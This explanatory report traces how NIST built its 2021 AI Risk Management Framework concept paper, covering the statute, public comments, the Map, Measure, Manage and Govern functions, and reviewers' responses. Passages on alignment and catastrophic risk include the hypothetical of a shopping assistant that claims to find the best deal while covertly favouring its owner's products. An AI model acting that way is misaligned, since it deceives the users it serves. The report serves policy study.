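# NIST's December 2021 Concept Paper for the AI Risk Management Framework

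## Why did NIST publish a concept paper before drafting the framework?

The *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, dated 13 December 2021, is an eight-page outline by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science and measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. It describes the planned AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build, use or evaluate artificial intelligence. NIST sketched the guide's structure, including four functions (top-level groups of risk management work), and asked the public for comments before producing a full draft. NIST published two drafts in 2022 and version 1.0 in January 2023.

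Before publishing the concept paper, NIST had already gathered one round of written comments and held a three-day workshop. It most likely added another step before drafting because neither had settled the framework's vocabulary or structure. NIST also could not require anyone to use the framework, so it had good reason to find out early what users would accept.

### The order from Congress

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Under the *National Institute of Standards and Technology Act* (1901), as amended, the agency keeps the national standards of measurement, develops test methods and works with industry on technical standards. It does not regulate AI, and it cannot fine a company for deploying an unsafe system or keep that system off the market. A NIST framework becomes legally binding only when someone else requires its use. In May 2017, President Trump ordered federal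 agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A regulator's rule or a contract can likewise require a private firm to use a NIST framework.

Congress mandated an AI framework in section 5301 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of the annual defence bill. According to NIST slides on the bill, it became law on 1 January 2021, when the Senate followed the House in overriding Trump's veto. NIST's director then had two years to "work to develop" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems, in collaboration with public and private organisations.

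Congress set six requirements for the framework. It had to provide standards, guidelines and procedures for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and mitigating its risks. It had to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including twelve that Congress named, such as explainability, safety, bias and verification. It had to provide case studies of its implementation, align with international standards "as appropriate", and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices. It could not require anyone to use a specific information technology product or service. According to a NIST chart summarizing the law, Section 5302 also directed the agency to seek input from experts and stakeholders in the public and private sectors, so NIST was legally required to consult, as it habitually did.

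Funding was less certain, because Congress had authorised money for NIST's AI work ($64 million in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025), but an authorisation only permits a later appropriation. The NIST slides include the line "No monies provided to carry out mandates".

In Section 5301, Congress made the framework voluntary and set its deadline and rough scope, but left its structure entirely to NIST.

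### The model NIST already had

NIST had two earlier frameworks to build on. It published the Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, revised it in 2018, and published the Privacy Framework in January 2020. Both consist of a Core, Profiles and Implementation Tiers.

The Core lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve and lets the organisation choose the method. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories. The 2018 version of the Cybersecurity Framework, still current in 2021, had five functions (Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), 23 categories and 108 subcategories. For example, the Identify function had an asset management category, and one outcome in that category was that the organisation has an inventory of its physical devices and systems.

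A Profile is a selection from the Core that fits one organisation's business and tolerance for risk. An organisation can draw up a Current Profile of the outcomes it already achieves and a Target Profile of those it wants, then plan its work to close the gap. The Tiers describe how thoroughly the organisation manages risk. In 2021 they were Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. An organisation at Partial handles risks case by case with little formal process, while one at Adaptive revises its practices based on past incidents and expected threats. NIST encouraged organisations to move up where the reduction in risk justified the cost, but did not intend all of them to reach Adaptive.

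The Privacy Framework kept the Cybersecurity Framework's tier names but changed the functions to Identify, Govern, Control, Communicate and Protect. Governance, which had been one category under Identify, became its own function.

The concept paper also had a precedent in the Privacy Framework outline, which NIST released in February 2019, some months before that framework's preliminary draft.

### The request for information

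NIST began the public work on AI with a request for information (RFI), published in the Federal Register (2021) on 29 July. NIST said the project responded to Congress and was consistent with recommendations by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and with a 2019 federal plan for AI standards. NIST conceded that defining trustworthiness in testable ways "remains a work in progress", and that people disagreed about who was responsible for it at each stage of a system's life.

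The notice listed eight attributes that NIST wanted the framework to have:

1. Consensus-driven, with regular updates through an open process. NIST named the Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks as its models for this.
2. Common definitions of risk and trustworthiness that hold across sectors.
3. Plain language that senior executives can follow, with enough technical depth for practitioners.
4. Adaptable to organisations of any size and sector, and to any AI technology or stage of the life cycle.
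5. Risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary and non-prescriptive: a catalogue of outcomes and approaches in place of uniform requirements.
6. Usable within an enterprise's existing risk management.
7. Consistent, where possible, with other approaches to AI risk, and neutral between legal regimes.
8. A "living document" that NIST could update as technology and understanding changed.

Most of this restates the statute or describes the two earlier frameworks. The fifth attribute is close to a definition of their Core. The eight attributes do not include the case studies that Congress required.

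NIST then asked respondents about twelve topics. It asked what organisations found hardest about managing AI risk (topic 1), and how they defined the characteristics (2) and principles (3) of trustworthy AI. It also asked how far their general risk management already covered AI risk (4), which standards and tools they used (5), how these related to regulatory requirements (6) and which other efforts the framework should align with (7). The other topics were inclusiveness (8), the framework's eight attributes (9) and structure (10), the workforce (11) and governance (12).

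Topic 10 mattered most for the concept paper. NIST asked for effective ways to structure the framework and for existing models. The only examples it named were two of its own, and it described their functions, categories, subcategories, profiles and tiers. Under topic 12, NIST asked to what extent the framework should cover governance, including the make-up of development teams, monitoring, and grievance and redress. This topic seems to have been added late, because the "and" that normally precedes the final item in a list comes before topic 11. Five months later, Govern was one of the four functions in the concept paper.

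Respondents initially had three weeks, until 19 August. Several asked for more time, and NIST extended the deadline to 15 September in a second notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). The notice appeared on 24 August, after the original deadline, so NIST also accepted all responses that had arrived in between.

### What the respondents wanted

NIST received 106 responses and published an analysis of them. Some respondents disagreed about the framework's purpose. In the RFI, NIST had defined "responding" to a risk as avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting it. In *C_TEC Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that avoidance was an infeasible standard for any technology and asked NIST to concentrate on mitigation. Six researchers at UC Berkeley (2021) instead urged NIST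 to encourage organisations to consider entirely avoiding AI systems that posed unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety. Part of the dispute is about what "avoiding" means. The Chamber treated it as a demand for error-free technology, while the Berkeley group meant a decision not to build or deploy a particular system, which is an ordinary option in risk management.

The same two respondents did agree that NIST should coordinate its work with existing standards, and both found the RFI's distinction between "characteristics" and "principles" unclear. NIST had listed accuracy, privacy and safety among the characteristics, and transparency, fairness and accountability as principles. The Chamber pointed out that some people would regard privacy as a principle. It also said that two of the characteristics conflict, because detailed explanations of a model can help an attacker copy it or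 expose personal data.

NIST's analysis noted that some respondents were concerned about events of low probability and very high impact, and it illustrated the concern with a quotation about catastrophe. The endnote wrongly credits the quotation to the Chamber of Commerce, whose letter has no passage on catastrophe. The quoted words are on page 7 of the UC Berkeley submission. A neighbouring endnote credits Berkeley with a phrase about "safe, ethical, and effective" AI that comes from the Chamber, so NIST probably transposed the two notes. The error gives the impression that the main lobby of American business had warned of catastrophic AI risk, when the Chamber actually wrote that some AI risks cannot be measured and that this should not restrain innovation.

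The Berkeley researchers cited a definition of global catastrophic risk that covers events such as those causing millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. They said such an event could happen if, for example, many critical services relied on the same general-purpose model and a single flaw made them fail together. They wanted the first version of the framework to include long-term risks because they thought near-term risk management decisions could affect those risks.

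Brown (2021), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposed that NIST look at AI through two "lenses". The first was aggregate risk, where an effect that is rare for each user becomes serious at scale. Brown gave the example of a recommendation system that radicalises 0.1% of its audience. The second was alignment, the problem of making sure that increasingly powerful systems pursue the objectives people intend. Englander and Wang (2021) urged NIST to approach AI safety researchers directly instead of waiting for their comments.

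Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, offered a method. The framework could use the standard formula

Risk = Probability × Consequence

and count consequences for society as well as for the organisation. To take invented numbers, a failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a million people scores 1,000, while one with an even chance of harming a hundred people scores 50. An organisation that looked only at likely events would rank them the other way round. The weakness of the method is the probability term, and Baum acknowledged it: many developers are poorly equipped to estimate the chances of novel or rare events, for which there is little or no data. He suggested that they might do better to assess the specific factors that raise or lower a risk, and that NIST could research how those factors work.

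### From the taxonomy to the concept paper

NIST first tried to settle the vocabulary in a draft dated 15 October 2021, *Taxonomy of AI Risk*. It divides the sources of risk into three categories by how they can be assessed. Technical attributes, such as accuracy and robustness, can be measured largely automatically. Socio-technical attributes, such as explainability and safety, depend on human judgement, since people may agree on a system's failure rate and still differ over whether it is safe enough. Guiding principles, such as fairness and accountability, express a society's values and vary with context. NIST mapped this scheme onto lists from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and a US executive order on federal use of AI.

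The draft did not fully resolve the confusion that respondents had complained about. It gives privacy as an example of a guiding principle on one page and as a socio-technical attribute a few pages later, and it does the reverse with transparency.

NIST then held the workshop online on 19–21 October. The published agenda (NIST, 2021) covered the need for a framework on the first day, measuring trustworthiness on the second and structure on the third. On the last day, one panel considered lessons from risk frameworks outside AI, and another discussed existing AI resources and whether to organise the work around the AI life cycle. So the structure was still under discussion two months before the concept paper, although the Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks gave NIST an obvious default.

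The eight-page concept paper let NIST commit to an arrangement of functions while it was still easy to change, before writing categories and subcategories to fit. The paper incorporated input from both the RFI and the workshop, according to NIST's note to reviewers. NIST (2021) released it on 14 December and invited comments until 25 January 2022. The schedule was already tight, since NIST was aiming for version 1.0 in "early 2023" and the two years that Congress had allowed would end on 1 January 2023. The initial draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) gave January 2023 as the month of issue, and the second draft came five months after the initial one. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a little over three weeks past the two-year mark.

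| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 becomes law; section 5301 gives NIST two years |
| 29 July 2021 | NIST publishes the RFI |
| 24 August 2021 | NIST announces the later deadline for responses |
| 15 September 2021 | The extended comment period closes |
| 15 October 2021 | Date of the draft taxonomy of AI risk |
| 19–21 October 2021 | NIST holds its first AI RMF workshop |
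| 13 December 2021 | Date of the concept paper, which NIST releases the next day |
| 25 January 2022 | Comments on the concept paper fall due |
| 17 March 2022 | Date of the initial draft |
| 18 August 2022 | Date of the second draft |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST releases AI RMF 1.0 |

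## What did the concept paper propose?

In the concept paper, NIST asked reviewers six questions about the planned framework: whether the approach was on the right track, whether the scope and audience were right, whether it had framed risk appropriately, whether the structure would work, whether the functions would work, and what was missing.

The paper's three primary audiences are those responsible for designing or developing AI systems, those responsible for using or deploying them, and those responsible for evaluating or governing them. NIST added a fourth group, people who may suffer harm or inequity from risks that AI creates or makes worse, and called it "a key motivating factor". It wanted all stakeholders to take part in risk management, including affected communities, "depending on the application". But the paper asks only that the team identifying a system's risks "ideally" include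 outsiders, so the organisation could decide whether to give a job applicant or a patient a say.

### The definition of risk

NIST defined risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and of its consequences, which could be good or bad. It wanted organisations to look for ways to increase AI's benefits as well as reduce threats to, for example, civil liberties.

Risk managers routinely call a possible benefit a risk, although this is odd in ordinary English. ISO 31000, the general standard published as *Risk management* (2018) by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive, negative or both. The standard is mainly concerned with an organisation's own objectives. NIST left objectives out of its definition, so harm to outsiders counts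 even if the organisation has no stake in preventing it. In its *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), the Future of Life Institute objected that if benefits were included, commercial pressure could lead firms to document them more fully than the harms.

NIST gave no formula for combining probability with consequences. One common reading is to multiply them, as Baum had proposed. Take two invented failures, one with a 2% chance of harming 500 people and the other with a 0.01% chance of harming 1,000,000:

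0.02 × 500 = 10 people harmed, on average

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 people harmed, on average

The first failure is 200 times as likely, yet the second has ten times the expected harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists this product of probability and severity as one of several meanings of the word. NIST's wording also allows an organisation to rate probability and consequences separately as low, medium or high and look up the result on a grid. Both failures might then be rated "low probability, high consequence", and the rating would not show the tenfold difference between them.

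### Catastrophic risk and alignment

In the overview, NIST wrote that managing AI risks presents unique challenges, such as evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". It named two considerations for scenarios that could bring costly outcomes or "catastrophic risks to society": managing the "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" and making sure that "ever more powerful" AI systems are aligned.

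NIST took this passage, almost word for word and without credit, from the Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information*, in which Brown proposed the two lenses. NIST cut "or even existential" after "catastrophic", removed "proactively" in two places, shortened "advanced or general AI systems" to "advanced AI systems", and added "costly outcomes" as a milder alternative to catastrophe. These edits make the passage less alarming but keep both of the institute's concerns. The concept paper also omits Brown's explanation of "aggregate", so someone reading only that paper would have to guess what was being added up.

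The institute had also suggested practical measures, including monitoring general-purpose systems after release for early signs of safety problems, and safety requirements for applicants for government AI research funding, but NIST included neither. Nothing in the four functions or in the paper's table of example categories (Table 1) puts the passage into practice. A conscientious organisation could still consider catastrophes, because Map covers risks to society and Measure covers likelihood and consequences. Alignment is harder to place, because no category covers whether a system pursues the objective that its developers intended. The nearest category concerns understanding a system's capabilities, targeted usage and goals, but "goals" there probably means what the organisation hopes to achieve with the system.

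### The four functions

NIST gave the Core the same layers as the Cybersecurity Framework and said the Core was not a checklist. The paper's Table 1 gives twelve example categories: three for Map, three for Measure, two for Manage and four for Govern. NIST left every subcategory blank and invited suggestions for further categories. The table below paraphrases the twelve categories and shows where ISO covers similar topics.

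| Function | Example category | Closest clause of ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Understanding of the context | 6.3 |
| Map | Understanding of the system's capabilities, targeted usage, goals and expected benefits over the status quo | None |
| Map | List of technical and socio-technical risks and harms to individuals, organisations and society | 6.4.2, loosely |
| Measure | Methods and metrics for the listed risks, including sensitivity, specificity and confidence levels | 6.4.3, in part |
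| Measure | Assessment of likelihood and consequences | 6.4.3 |
| Measure | Evaluation of existing security controls | 6.4.3 |
| Manage | Cost-benefit analysis, including the cost of not using AI or whether to build or deploy the system at all | 6.5.2, loosely |
| Manage | Identification, preparation and implementation of responses | 6.5.3, loosely |
| Govern | Identification of resources, including tools, AI engineers and contingencies | 6.5.3, in part |
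| Govern | Planned monitoring and review, with clear responsibilities | 6.6, nearly verbatim |
| Govern | Documentation and transparent reporting | 6.7, nearly verbatim |
| Govern | Decisions informed by a team diverse in demographics and discipline | None |

**Map.** The organisation establishes a system's context and enumerates the related risks. Context includes the domain, intended use, period, place, social environment, cultural norms, and the users and their expectations. NIST used "enumerate" to mean both listing and understanding the risks, including those from the data, the model and how people use the system. It wanted a diverse team from several departments to do this work.

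Map also informs the decision not to go ahead. An organisation may conclude that AI is "unwarranted or inappropriate" compared with the status quo, and so stop development or refrain from deployment. Under NIST's proposal, the organisation bases this decision on an analysis of benefits, costs and risks, which can be qualitative. Table 1 puts the cost-benefit analysis under Manage, so the decision involves both functions.

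Map works best for a system with a known purpose. The Future of Life Institute had warned NIST that developers of general-purpose systems cannot predict all the ways people will use or misuse them, and had asked for a framework that did not depend on such predictions. NIST nevertheless defined context by "the domain and intended use", in the singular. The developer of a large language model would struggle to specify these, unlike the maker of a tool that reads chest X-rays.

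**Measure.** The organisation analyses, quantifies or tracks the risks on its list "where possible", so that it can decide how to handle them. The analysis may cover uncertainties, trade-offs, scenarios and the effectiveness of existing controls. NIST accepted both qualitative and quantitative methods, which is sensible because many AI harms lack an agreed metric. It did not say what to do with a risk that neither can assess, and this is a problem in Manage, where organisations rank risks by "measured severity". Rare catastrophes are among the risks most likely to be affected. Baum had already told NIST that many developers were poorly equipped to estimate them.

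Under **Manage**, the organisation sets priorities and chooses among five responses. It can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that causes it, mitigate it by making the harm less likely or less severe, share it with another party, transfer it (to an insurer, for example), or accept it. NIST also asked organisations to consider how a new system would interact with existing arrangements and what the transition would cost. The organisation also watches for risks it missed at first and adds them to the list.

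NIST had used the same five responses in the Federal Register notice, and they come from its older guidance on information security, according to its glossary entry for *risk response*. In Table 1, however, the heading for Manage omits "avoided". This is more likely a slip than a concession to the Chamber of Commerce, which had objected to avoidance, because the first category under that heading includes the question of whether to develop or deploy the system at all.

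The five responses also fit poorly with the two-sided definition of risk, since an organisation would not want to mitigate a benefit. The same NIST glossary entry includes a definition from another NIST publication that lists separate responses for positive risks, which an organisation can realise, share, enhance or accept. NIST did not use that list in the concept paper. Manage covers benefits mainly through the cost-benefit analysis.

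In the **Govern** function, the organisation sets policies, processes and operating procedures and specifies who is responsible for what, to build a culture of risk management in which people carry out the chosen responses consistently. NIST wanted governance to be both a separate function and part of every other one, and acknowledged that it could have come first. It put Govern last to emphasise that governance has to continue throughout a system's life, because strong oversight at the start does little good if it lapses as the system changes.

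The reasoning is a little strained, since readers could just as easily take the last item for the last step. The paper's diagram makes the point better by showing governance running through all the other functions. It also shows risk management across four stages: pre-design, design and development, test and evaluation, and deployment, which includes monitoring and, eventually, decommissioning.

### An illustration: a hiring tool

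The following example is invented; NIST did not include one. A retailer wants to buy software that scores CVs and passes the best ones to its recruiters.

In Map, the retailer describes the context in which recruiters will use the software, which is handling applications for shop jobs in one country. It compares the software with the status quo, in which recruiters read every CV. A team from recruitment, legal and IT, ideally with some job-seekers, then lists the risks. These include that the software could put suitable people at a disadvantage because of a career break, that it could disadvantage women as a group, that the company could be sued, and that some people could be shut out of a whole line of work if many employers buy the same product.

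In the Measure function, the retailer tests the software on 1,000 past applications, 200 of which its recruiters had judged suitable. The software passes 160 of the 200, a sensitivity of 80%, and rejects 720 of the other 800, a specificity of 90%. The retailer then splits the 200 suitable applicants by sex. The software passes 90 of the 100 men and 70 of the 100 women. If the retailer receives 50,000 applications a year in the same proportions, the software will turn away 1,500 suitable women and 500 suitable men.

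In the Manage function, the retailer can avoid the risk by not buying the software. It can mitigate the risk by asking the vendor to retrain the model, or by having recruiters reread the rejected CVs. It can share or transfer the legal costs through its contract with the vendor, although that doesn't help the women. It can also accept the gap. If it chooses retraining and a recruiter notices six months later that the software marks down foreign qualifications, the retailer adds this to the list and measures it too.

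Govern covers who can suspend the software, who pays for the next test, when the next review is due, and where the results go.

The retailer could not determine from the four functions whether 70 against 90 is acceptable. A competitor could find the same gap, accept it, record its reasons and also say that it had followed the framework. NIST intended the framework to be "voluntary, and non-prescriptive", so it left that judgement to the organisation and any applicable discrimination law.

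### What came from ISO 31000

NIST cited ISO 31000 in three footnotes, covering the purpose of Map, the note on risk analysis under Measure, and the closing section on effectiveness. Other parts of the paper also draw on the standard but don't cite it. The stated purpose of Manage joins two sentences from different clauses of the standard, one on evaluating risk and one on treating it. The instruction to consider "actual and perceived consequences" for stakeholders also comes from ISO 31000, as do the Govern categories on monitoring and reporting.

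Some of NIST's small changes to ISO's wording matter. NIST changed ISO's "appropriate mechanisms" for reporting to "transparent mechanisms as appropriate". ISO asked about the effectiveness of existing controls, but NIST's category covers only "security controls", an odd restriction for a framework that is also about bias and privacy. ISO listed "sensitivity and confidence levels" as factors in risk analysis, where sensitivity presumably means how far a result depends on its assumptions. NIST added "specificity", which seems to make the phrase about a classifier's error rates.

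NIST borrowed sentences from the clause on risk analysis for Measure but left out a useful part. In that part, ISO warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, that this is a problem when the consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques usually gives more insight. Including it would have given the catastrophic-risk passage at least a small connection to the functions.

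Borrowing from ISO fit Congress's request for alignment with international standards, and companies that already used ISO 31000 would recognise the process. But it also left much of the Core generic. Most of the twelve categories would suit a chemical plant with a few words changed, although NIST had called the framework an initial attempt to describe how AI risks differ from others. NIST's main additions to ISO were the attention to harm outside the organisation, the comparison with not using AI, and the diverse team.

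### The unfinished parts

The concept paper describes profiles in three sentences. NIST wrote that they would help users prioritise activities and outcomes according to their values, mission, business needs and risks. Profiles could offer guidance for specific uses, or show how to manage risk in one sector, in one technology or at one stage of the life cycle. NIST did not include a sample profile or mention the Cybersecurity Framework's Current and Target Profiles.

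NIST described Implementation Tiers in a single sentence. They would support decisions and communication about whether an organisation had sufficient processes and resources, including engineers and tools, to manage its AI risks and achieve the outcomes in its Profiles. NIST did not say how many tiers there would be, name them, or explain how an organisation would move between them. Much of the sentence, including the phrase "engineers with appropriate AI expertise", repeats the first Govern category.

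The short closing section on effectiveness encourages organisations to evaluate the framework's performance periodically and share what they learn with NIST, but it proposes no measure of success.

The paper also repeats the eight attributes from the RFI in a new order. NIST barely changed three of them, on consensus, consistency with other approaches and being a living document, and it added "cost-effective" to the one on being voluntary and non-prescriptive. It reworded the other four more heavily:

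- **Plain language** became "Be clear". The intended readers now included government officials and leaders of non-governmental organisations, and the framework was to help organisations communicate risks to customers and the public.
- **Common definitions** became "common language and understanding". NIST added metrics and dropped the promise to define trust and trustworthiness.
- **Adaptability** became suitability for both general and context-specific uses. The explicit commitment to organisations of all sizes disappeared.
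- **Usability** within existing risk management became "Be easily usable", with a new reference to desired actions and outcomes.

NIST also left out the sentence after the living-document attribute in the Federal Register, where it had said that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first version. The Future of Life Institute had objected that the phrase was highly subjective and could lead to too much acceptance of risk.

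The concept paper's largest gap is its treatment of trustworthiness. NIST promised a focus on "measurable criteria" for trustworthiness but did not list any characteristics, although it had named several in the RFI and sorted them into groups in the draft taxonomy two months earlier. A footnote in Table 1 refers readers to the taxonomy for technical and socio-technical risks, but the table omits the taxonomy's other group, the guiding principles of fairness, accountability and transparency.

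## What did reviewers say, and which suggestions were taken up?

Reviewers had six weeks, until 25 January 2022, to answer NIST's six questions. Only some of their letters are known. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about 90 entries, but no similar public list has been found for the concept paper. Most of the known letters are on the senders' own websites, and none is from a civil-rights or consumer group. Some letters are known only because their senders mentioned them later. These senders include the UC Berkeley researchers; the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies; and three individuals, Sheh, Geappen and Dietman, who were pleased to see NIST use feedback from them and others in the second draft.

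NIST wrote that the initial draft of March 2022 incorporated the feedback on the concept paper, but it did not say which comments led to which changes. It had also heard some of the same ideas in 2021, so a change that matches a comment may have had another source.

In the known letters, no reviewer asked NIST to start again. The software industry association BSA (2022) and the carmakers' association, in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Request for Comment on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2022), both liked that the proposal resembled the Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks, which companies already knew. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) were just as positive. In CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, they mainly asked NIST to keep the proposal and "not water it down".

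### What to ask of high-stakes systems

Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues raised the main doubt about a voluntary framework in *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*. Most of the seven contributors belonged to the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They argued that market forces often wouldn't be enough, because organisations adopt automated decision-making to save time, and managing the risks to other people is slow and costly. They compared AI to food and medicines, where consumers can't inspect the risks themselves and the government sets standards.

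They proposed sorting systems by "integrity level". Systems that could endanger life would be at the top, followed by those in regulated areas such as hiring, credit and housing. A system with a million customers would also need more safeguards than a small one. At the higher levels, NIST would set stricter standards for testing, auditing decisions that may have caused harm, recording where data came from, and providing redress. If NIST couldn't require specific tasks, they wanted organisations to at least disclose which of their level's conditions they had met.

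NIST could not make the framework compulsory, because Congress had ordered a voluntary one. It could still have made its recommendations more demanding for higher-stakes systems, or encouraged disclosure, but it did neither in the initial draft. NIST left risk thresholds to system owners, industries, communities and regulators, and added that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system.

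Industry groups also wanted a way to sort systems, partly so that less risky ones would face fewer requirements. BSA asked for criteria for judging the overall risk of a particular use, but did not want NIST to label whole industries as high-risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted companies to be free to focus on the most relevant applications. ITI asked NIST to distinguish human-facing systems, such as hiring tools, from others, such as weather analysis. ITI (2022) repeated the request in its comments on the initial draft, arguing that applying the same requirements to both would burden companies and hinder innovation. But the line is hard to draw. ITI counted software that looks for defects on a factory floor as not human-facing, yet if that software passes a faulty brake, someone could die. In its comments on the second draft, ITI said that NIST had still adopted neither the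 distinction nor any criteria for evaluating risk.

The Future of Life Institute wanted NIST to recognise that some applications and development practices may be unacceptable however well a company mitigates their risks. It cited a German government commission that had considered complete or partial bans on the riskiest systems. Its own concerns included physical and cyber weapons, AI-powered viruses and hacking tools, and AI systems that recursively improve themselves. In the initial draft, NIST acknowledged that some risks are unacceptable, in which case the question is whether to build the system at all. NIST did not list any such systems, and the concept paper had already allowed for a decision not to build or deploy.

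### Catastrophic risk and general-purpose systems

Three of the letters endorsed the passage on catastrophic risk and alignment. The Future of Life Institute's praise means little, since the institute had supplied most of the wording. CSER asked NIST to keep and expand the passage, and noted that the British government's 2021 AI strategy had raised similar concerns. The ACM members' support means more, because extreme risk is not their committee's speciality. Baeza-Yates and colleagues also pointed out that small effects can add up, as when a recommendation system polarises someone's beliefs over several years. NIST nevertheless left the passage out of the initial draft, as Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) pointed out on behalf of the Berkeley group in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*.

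For narrower systems, the Future of Life Institute suggested "loyalty" as an intermediate step towards alignment. A loyal system serves its users' interests transparently. A shopping assistant that claims to find the best deal but favours its owner's products would not be loyal, even if it did exactly what its developers intended. NIST did not include loyalty in the initial draft.

Reviewers also objected that the concept paper assumed each system had one purpose. CSER pointed out that foundation models, such as GPT-3 and BERT, can underlie many other models and products and have no single "intended use". The Future of Life Institute suggested making "domain" and "use" plural throughout. But in the initial draft, NIST told organisations to define "the specific task" and narrow the system's scope as far as possible.

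CSER wanted a separate profile for foundation models. It cited their training on large amounts of scraped data and the risk of many products failing together, which the Berkeley researchers had raised in 2021. It also suggested profiles for the eight areas that the EU's proposed AI Act classed as high-risk, including education, law enforcement and border control. NIST deferred all profiles in the initial draft and invited others to contribute them. In June 2022, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* again recommended a profile for general-purpose AI and gave examples of guidance under each of the four functions.

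NIST posted a draft Generative AI Profile on 29 April 2024 and published the final version that July. The profile partly fulfils CSER's request, but not all foundation models are generative. BERT, for instance, is mainly used to classify and interpret text. The 2022 letters probably influenced the profile only indirectly at most, because President Biden had ordered NIST in October 2023 to produce a generative AI companion to the framework.

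### Risks that are hard to measure

CSER worried that risks nobody could yet measure would "fall through the cracks" of the Measure function. It quoted the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had asked NIST in 2021 for guidance on such risks. Baeza-Yates and colleagues made a similar request, saying that long timescales and uncertainty might make measurement impossible.

ITI also wanted guidance, but where CSER feared that organisations would forget risks they couldn't measure, ITI feared overreaction. In its comments on the initial draft, ITI said that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high, and that missing data should not justify halting a technology. An organisation can often address both concerns by releasing a system and monitoring it closely. That doesn't work if the possible harm is severe and irreversible, because the organisation may not get the missing data until the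 harm occurs.

NIST added a discussion of measurement problems to the initial draft. It also added an outcome under Measure that organisations should have ways to track risks over time, particularly those that current techniques cannot easily assess. This partly answers CSER and resembles the Future of Life Institute's proposal for a tracking plan, although the institute also wanted organisations to specify how often they would reassess each risk. NIST did not say whether an organisation should go ahead while a risk remains difficult to assess.

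### "Respond" and "Share"

ITI wanted a fifth function, "Respond", for dealing with incidents such as breaches, deteriorating models and unexpected harm. Organisations try to prevent cyberattacks but also plan for the ones that succeed, and ITI thought they should do the same for AI. It also suggested a database of good practice, so that organisations could learn from one another's incidents.

The concept paper omitted incident response. In the initial draft, NIST added it to the plans for monitoring a system after deployment, which are part of the Manage function. In its comments on the second draft, ITI said it had been asking for a separate function since the concept paper, and that including incident response in Manage downplayed the need for a discrete plan. It pointed out that the Cybersecurity Framework has separate functions for responding and recovering, even though recovery is technically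 part of a response. NIST kept the four functions in version 1.0, so ITI got some of the content it wanted but not a separate function.

CSER suggested adding a different function, "Share", because the four functions could give the impression that each organisation manages only its own risks, by itself. Under Share, organisations would exchange information, best practice and new techniques. CSER said that NIST could instead emphasise collaboration across the existing functions. NIST did not add the function, and the name would have been confusing, because "sharing" a risk was already one of the five responses under Manage. But NIST made a small change in the initial draft that fits CSER's alternative, adding communication "between organizations" to the attribute on plain language.

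### Suppliers and affected people

The initial draft matches the letters most closely on AI that organisations buy. CSER suggested treating procurement staff as a fifth audience, since they have to work out whether a product is safe and does what the seller claims. Baeza-Yates and colleagues were concerned that developers reuse datasets and models in contexts they weren't designed for, which diffuses responsibility. They wanted organisations to validate the components they acquire.

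In the initial draft, NIST included people who procure AI among the framework's main users. It also added a Govern category for third-party software and data, which covers what organisations expect of suppliers and what they will do if something goes wrong. NIST did not explicitly call for validation. It also did not address a more basic problem that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation had raised: a company may not know that a supplier's product contains AI, and so won't apply its AI policies to it.

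NIST did less for the people whom AI systems affect. The ACM members wanted organisations to involve affected communities in identifying risks and to give people a way to question decisions and obtain redress. The initial draft includes plans for "user feedback, appeal and override", but only appeal is new, since the caption to the concept paper's diagram already included feedback and override. The wording also leaves unclear who can appeal. If a recruiter uses a hiring tool, the rejected applicant has the most reason to appeal but isn't the tool's user. Govern has a new and more helpful outcome, which is that organisations prioritise considering and adjudicating outsiders' feedback about possible harm.

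The ACM members also wanted NIST to encourage third-party testing of deployed systems, especially for errors that affect particular groups. In the initial draft, NIST suggested that, "ideally", an independent party or experts who had not built the system would judge whether its benefits outweigh its risks. That judgement is about whether to proceed, and does not provide the continued testing the ACM members wanted.

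One comment on inclusion is hard to date. NIST filed *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Standards, with the comments on the initial draft, but the page and line numbers it cites match the concept paper. The centre wanted NIST to name people with disabilities among the stakeholders and to remove "ideally" from the advice to include outsiders in the Map team. The initial draft has a Govern category that mentions accessibility, but if the comment arrived with the others in spring 2022, it came too late to influence that category.

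### Requests for more detail

Baeza-Yates and colleagues found the purpose of the categories, profiles and tiers unclear and asked for case studies, which Congress had also required. BSA warned that the paper's abstract discussion of risk could obscure the framework's practical value, and it wanted hypothetical examples. BSA and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NIST to use its draft taxonomy of AI risk.

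NIST used the taxonomy. The initial draft has a long section on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which the concept paper lacked. NIST also filled in the subcategories, but it left the examples for a later practice guide and omitted the Tiers.

The table below covers some of the more specific requests.

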